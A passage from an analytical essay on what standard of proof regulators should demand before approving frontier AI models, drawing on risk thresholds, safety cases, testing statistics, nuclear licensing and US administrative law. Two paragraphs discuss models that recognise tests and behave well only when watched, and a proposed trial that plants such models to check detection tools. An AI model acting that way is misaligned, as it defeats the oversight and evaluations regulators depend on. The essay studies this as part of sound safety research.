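Competition can also lower the proof required. If rivals will soon offer a similar model, approving this one may add only 5 of the 100 units of harm. With a benefit of 10, the ratio of harm to benefit falls to one half, and the regulator should approve a model that is only 34% likely to be safe. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, generally preferred to measure the increase in risk that a model causes. They also warned that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A national regulator can avoid part of this problem by applying one rule to every developer in the country, though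 it has little control over foreign ones.

The first premise is therefore about particular abilities. It is strongest for help with biological weapons, because the harm could be enormous and irreversible, and a developer can withhold the most dangerous help while keeping most of the model's ordinary uses. It is weaker for a general improvement in reasoning, which helps nearly everyone who uses the model.

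### Risk thresholds and standards of proof

A regulator can respond to greater possible harm by lowering the risk it accepts, without changing the standard of proof. The Dutch nuclear industry works this way, according to Koessler and colleagues. An accident that kills 10 people may have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and one that kills 100 people at most 1 in 10 million, so ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. A separate rule has to determine how sure anyone must be that a plant meets these limits.

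In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues write that the confidence required should also rise with the harm a system could do. A developer can sometimes gain confidence by making a weaker claim, such as that the risk of harm is low rather than zero.

An example shows why lowering the risk threshold may not be enough. Take a regulator who accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance that a model will contribute to a biological attack. The developer argues that the chance is only 1 in a million. The regulator is 95% confident that the argument is sound, but thinks the chance could be 1 in 1,000 if it is not. The overall risk is then

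$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{20{,}000}.$$

That total is five times the limit. If the developer instead claimed a risk of 1 in 10 million with the same confidence, the total would hardly change, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. To meet the limit, confidence in the original argument would have to reach about 99.1%. A regulator that will accept only a tiny risk therefore has to consider how confident it is in the developer's argument.

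The calculation also suggests that a regulator who could estimate the overall risk, including the chance that the safety argument is mistaken, would not need a separate standard of proof and could compare that risk with the limit. In practice nobody knows how likely a new kind of safety argument is to be wrong, or how bad things would be if it were, so a standard of proof is a rough substitute for those numbers.

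The regulator should still avoid counting the same doubt twice. Koessler and colleagues account for uncertainty by lowering the risk threshold, which gives a "margin of safety" that should be larger when harm is irreversible. If the threshold already includes this margin, also demanding extreme confidence may block models whose risks are acceptable. Courts risked a similar mistake when they distrusted accounts about deeds and then raised the standard of proof for the same reason.

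The second premise is harder to defend when the imagined harm is human extinction. If wrongly approving a model is judged vastly worse than wrongly refusing one, the formula requires near-certainty that the model is safe, so even a far-fetched story about disaster could block a harmless model. But a far-fetched story can also favour approval, for instance if a refused model might have stopped a plague. The formula is only as reliable as its estimates, and extreme estimates are the least reliable. Regulators could do what American courts do and compare the two errors to choose among a few levels of proof, rather than requiring whatever level the formula gives, however extreme.

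### Capability as a measure of danger

Koessler and colleagues treat the computation used to train a model as a rough indicator of its capabilities, and those capabilities as a rough indicator of its risk. They would use computation to pick out models for closer study because it is easy to measure early. Risk matters most but is very hard to estimate, so they recommend relying mainly on capabilities for now, although risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

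Who can use a model, and how many people do, can matter more than how capable it is. Suppose a strong model enables 10 units of harm for each malicious user and a weak one enables 1. If the strong model is open only to vetted testers, one of whom is malicious, and the weak model reaches a thousand malicious users, the expected harm is 10 from the strong model and 1,000 from the weak one. A rule based only on capability would require stronger proof for the strong model, even though the weak one is expected to enable 100 times as much harm.

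Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A company that offers a model only through its own service can watch for misuse and close accounts. Publishing weights therefore makes a wrongful approval much harder to correct, even though the model's abilities are the same.

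These are good reasons to assign levels to a model together with its planned use. A regulator could require moderate proof for a monitored service and much stronger proof for publishing the weights. It would also have to revise the levels as conditions change, since the ability to exploit a software flaw becomes less dangerous once most users have patched it.

Measuring a model's abilities before release is also difficult. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers specify what an aircraft should do before they build it, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after they train it. Different instructions, added tools or further training can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. A company may also change its model without telling the businesses that build on it.

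A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. *Affirmative safety* noted in 2024 that systems could sometimes do this and that experts expected more powerful ones to be better at it. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is 80% likely to be safe, and a safe model always passes the test. A pass raises the probability of safety to about 98% if a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, but only to about 82% if a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 90% of the time. Running the same test again adds little evidence, because a model that recognised it once will probably do so again.

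Examining a model's internal workings could help. *Affirmative safety* proposed a trial in which researchers train some models to obey only when watched, mix them with honest models that behave identically on the test questions, and check whether a developer's tools can tell the two groups apart. In 2024 its authors knew of no result from this type of research that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

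Supporters of graded proof can reply that a regulator needs only enough accuracy to sort models into a few levels, and can choose the higher level when in doubt. OpenAI did roughly this when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. But if tests become less informative as models improve, regulators who follow this rule will put more and more models in the top level, including harmless ones. The third premise is therefore only partly true, because capability tests can show that a model deserves more scrutiny but are much less reliable for showing that it deserves less.

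### What tests can prove

The trial counts for emergency safety systems come from a simple formula, which applies to AI models too. If a system fails once in every 1,000 uses, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.999 to the power *n*. For 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5%:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000.$$

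With a single failure, the number of tests needed rises to about 4,740. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not very safe for a popular service, since one that answered 10 million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why testing cannot establish the extreme reliability that some critical software needs. Aviation rules call for catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years. They also showed that if the only evidence that a program is reliable is a thousand hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running for another thousand without failing. They doubted that careful design methods or good experience with earlier products could supply enough of the missing evidence.

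This calculation is harder to apply to AI systems because it assumes that the trials resemble real use. An attacker searches for a request that gets past the safeguards, and thousands of ordinary requests may include nothing similar. Testers also can't run 3,000 trials of a biological attack, so they rely on substitutes such as questions about laboratory work. The developer then has to show that good results on the substitute mean low risk in the real world.

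### Confidence in safety cases

Developers respond by combining tests with other evidence in a safety case. The conclusion of a safety case can be much less certain than any of its parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of an argument that a model could not significantly help with cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%. Reaching 99% confidence in the conclusion, the level that corresponds to a cost ratio of 100, would require about 99.9% in each.

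The authors doubted that developers could reach such figures, especially for claims about the future. They noted that the result depends on how a developer builds the argument. Two separate arguments for the same conclusion, each 90% likely to be sound, together give 99% confidence if their flaws are unrelated. But two arguments by the same staff, based on the same tests, may well share a flaw. Barrett and colleagues therefore want outside challengers to look for mistakes.

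Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in the safety of ordinary machines, raise a more basic objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases mostly treat a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong just before release. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but those tests are only one step in an argument that starts with the design. An AI developer could likewise begin its safety case before training, for example by changing the training to limit what the model learns about weapons. Otherwise the case may become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

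This criticism makes the fourth premise more plausible in one way, because evidence about design and training does not depend on a model behaving honestly in tests. It also means that a developer who starts collecting evidence after training may be too late. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast.

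A polished document can also make an official more confident without making a model safer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry about decision-makers who work under time pressure and rely on AI-written documents. They propose that decision-makers demonstrate that they can explain the safety argument, make predictions from it and challenge it. They devised tests of this ability but had not yet tried them on anyone. Such a check would suit a high standard of proof, because a belief based on a misunderstood report is a poor reason to approve a model.

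Some developers have offered almost no proof that their safeguards are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 10% on this criterion. The company had acknowledged that it needed such proof before release but had not provided any.

### The objection that an unreachable standard is a ban

If nobody can prove that a highly capable model is safe, a rule requiring that proof bans the model. Opponents of such a rule think a legislature that wants a ban should enact one openly. But wrongly accepting a claim that a model is safe is no less harmful because the claim is hard to prove. The same is true of claims based on psychiatric evidence in civil commitment.

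Suppose the best evidence anyone can produce makes a model 95% likely to be safe. If approving an unsafe model is 10 times as bad as banning a safe one, the regulator should approve it. If it is 100 times as bad, the regulator should ban the model for as long as the evidence stays that weak.

The developer can also lower the stakes instead of gathering more evidence. If limiting the model to supervised users cuts the possible harm from 100 to 10 while the benefit stays at 1, the 95% it already has is enough. The rule then forbids general release but allows supervised use, and the developer has a reason to build better safeguards.

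The reply is weaker if developers can evade the ban by moving abroad or training models in secret, because the regulator then gives up the benefits of a supervised model and prevents little of the harm. It is also weaker if the regulator cannot say what evidence would be enough. A company has a research goal if it knows it must detect 99 out of 100 deliberately deceptive models, but if it hears only that its proof is insufficient, it may spend its money on lobbying.

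The fourth premise is therefore false at present for the most demanding claims. This does not defeat the argument for graded proof, but it means the rule might permit only restricted use at the highest levels for years. At the lower levels, the rule would mostly separate good evidence from bad.

### Levels fixed in advance

A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide that the risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues favour setting risk thresholds beforehand partly because this makes such reasoning harder. OpenAI defined new security requirements when Astra already existed, which shows how easily setting requirements can overlap with work on a model.

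A company that cannot change a fixed threshold may also be tempted to lower its estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different experts judge separate steps of a biological attack, such as getting the idea, acquiring the material and releasing the weapon, so that no single expert controls the final estimate. A regulator could also make its own estimate.

The argument for deciding case by case is stronger for AI approval than for most courts. A regulator would see only a few of the most advanced models each year, and each might have abilities that nobody considered when the levels were set. The International Court of Justice is in a similar position. With fixed levels, a developer could also stop training just below a threshold, or release a model that barely avoids the stricter rules. Feakins and colleagues add that safety cases are supposed to let developers justify different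 designs, which rigid rules would prevent.

A regulator can meet much of this objection by announcing the required confidence in advance, such as 99% for a certain level, and letting each developer choose how to reach it. The aircraft-style procedure in *Certified Safe* goes further, because the regulator tailors the requirements to each model but settles them before anyone runs the final experiments. The levels could change every year, but not while an application is pending.

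This is a good reason to accept the fifth premise for the standard of proof and to reject it for the detailed tests. Numerical levels still deserve some caution, because a confidence of 99% is at least as hard to measure as a risk. Koessler and colleagues thought that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

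In most American cases on the clear and convincing standard, the government has the burden of proof. Under an approval scheme a private company has it, so a strict standard protects the public. If the regulator wrongly refused its model, the company would lose revenue, whereas individuals in the American cases could lose their liberty or their children. Chief Justice Burger thought a high standard showed respect for the individual, but that reason has no clear counterpart here. The argument for graded proof therefore depends almost entirely on comparing the harm of wrongly approving a model with the harm of wrongly refusing one.

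The company also has to prove something about the future. Commitment hearings involve predictions too, but nuclear licensing is a closer comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers whether there is "reasonable assurance" that an applicant will comply with its rules (*§ 50.40 Common standards*). When the operator of the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey applied to renew its licence, nobody knew how fast the steel shell around the reactor would corrode. An NRC licensing board (2007) ruled for the operator because it had shown that its planned measurements and other maintenance gave reasonable assurance of an adequate safety margin.

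The operator could thus rely partly on measurements it had not yet made. An AI developer could make a similar argument about monitoring a model after release. That argument is reasonable for harm that builds up slowly, as corrosion does, but much less reasonable for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe before anybody noticed.

Nuclear law also divides approval into steps. In a 1961 case about a reactor, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a company needed a permit to build and then a licence to operate, and that the agency had to find the reactor safe before it could operate. Several AI proposals similarly require permission to train a model and then permission to release it. But a newly trained model, unlike a reactor without fuel, may already be dangerous, because thieves could copy it or the company could use it internally. AI approval would therefore need substantial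 proof earlier in the process.

Finally, courts rely on opponents to expose weak evidence. At Oyster Creek, citizens' groups fought the renewal through a two-day hearing and then petitioned the NRC to review the decision. An AI company might face only an agency with fewer experts and less information than the company has. As when a parent calls no witnesses, a higher standard of proof will not reveal what the other side left out.

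Outside researchers could take the opponent's place if they could check the results. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) urges a leading AI research conference to require that the papers it publishes allow such checks. Where full publication would be dangerous, authors would share their materials under controls and make narrower claims. An agency could likewise refuse to rely on any result that no independent group had been able to test. That might improve its decisions more than a higher standard of proof would.

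### The standard when a US statute is silent

Congress might create an agency to approve AI models without setting a standard of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981) indicates which standard would apply. The commission had found that Steadman, who managed several mutual funds, committed fraud and other violations, and it permanently barred him from working with investment advisers. He argued that such a severe penalty, based on indirect evidence of his intent, required clear and convincing proof.

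Justice Brennan, writing for seven justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work. When a statute requires an agency to decide a case on the record after a hearing, the Act puts the burden of proof on whoever seeks the order and requires the order to be "in accordance with the reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". Steadman thought these words described only the quality of the evidence, but Brennan read them as also setting a standard of proof. He concluded from the Act's history that Congress had meant a preponderance of the evidence, and he left it to Congress to decide whether severe consequences called for a higher standard. Steadman had not claimed that the Constitution required one.

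An AI developer seeking approval at such a hearing would have the burden of proof, but would only need to show that its model more likely than not met the legal requirements. The agency could not demand clear and convincing evidence merely because the model was unusually dangerous. If the statute did not call for a hearing on the record, *Steadman* would not settle which standard applied, and judges might choose it themselves. *E.M.D. Sales* suggests that they would still start from a preponderance of the evidence. The constitutional exceptions in *Addington* and *Santosky* protect people from the government, and would not help members of the public who wanted a company to prove more.

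Nuclear law uses a vaguer phrase, "reasonable assurance" of safety. Opponents of the North Anna plant in Virginia argued that this meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A court disagreed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1976). It left open whether the phrase required a clear preponderance, because geological studies had proved beyond a reasonable doubt that the fault at the site was not dangerous under the agency's definition. For penalties, the NRC's *Degree of Proof Necessary in a Regulatory Enforcement Action*, based on a memorandum written nine months after *Steadman*, gives the ordinary standard of a preponderance.

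A strict limit on risk would not make up for a low standard of proof. Suppose the statute allows only a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, and the agency is 51% sure that a model meets this limit exactly. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 when the agency is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 2,000, fifty times what Congress meant to allow. Under *Steadman* the agency would still have to find that the developer had proved its case. To prevent this, Congress would have to write the higher standard into the statute, or define the limit so that it includes the agency's own uncertainty.
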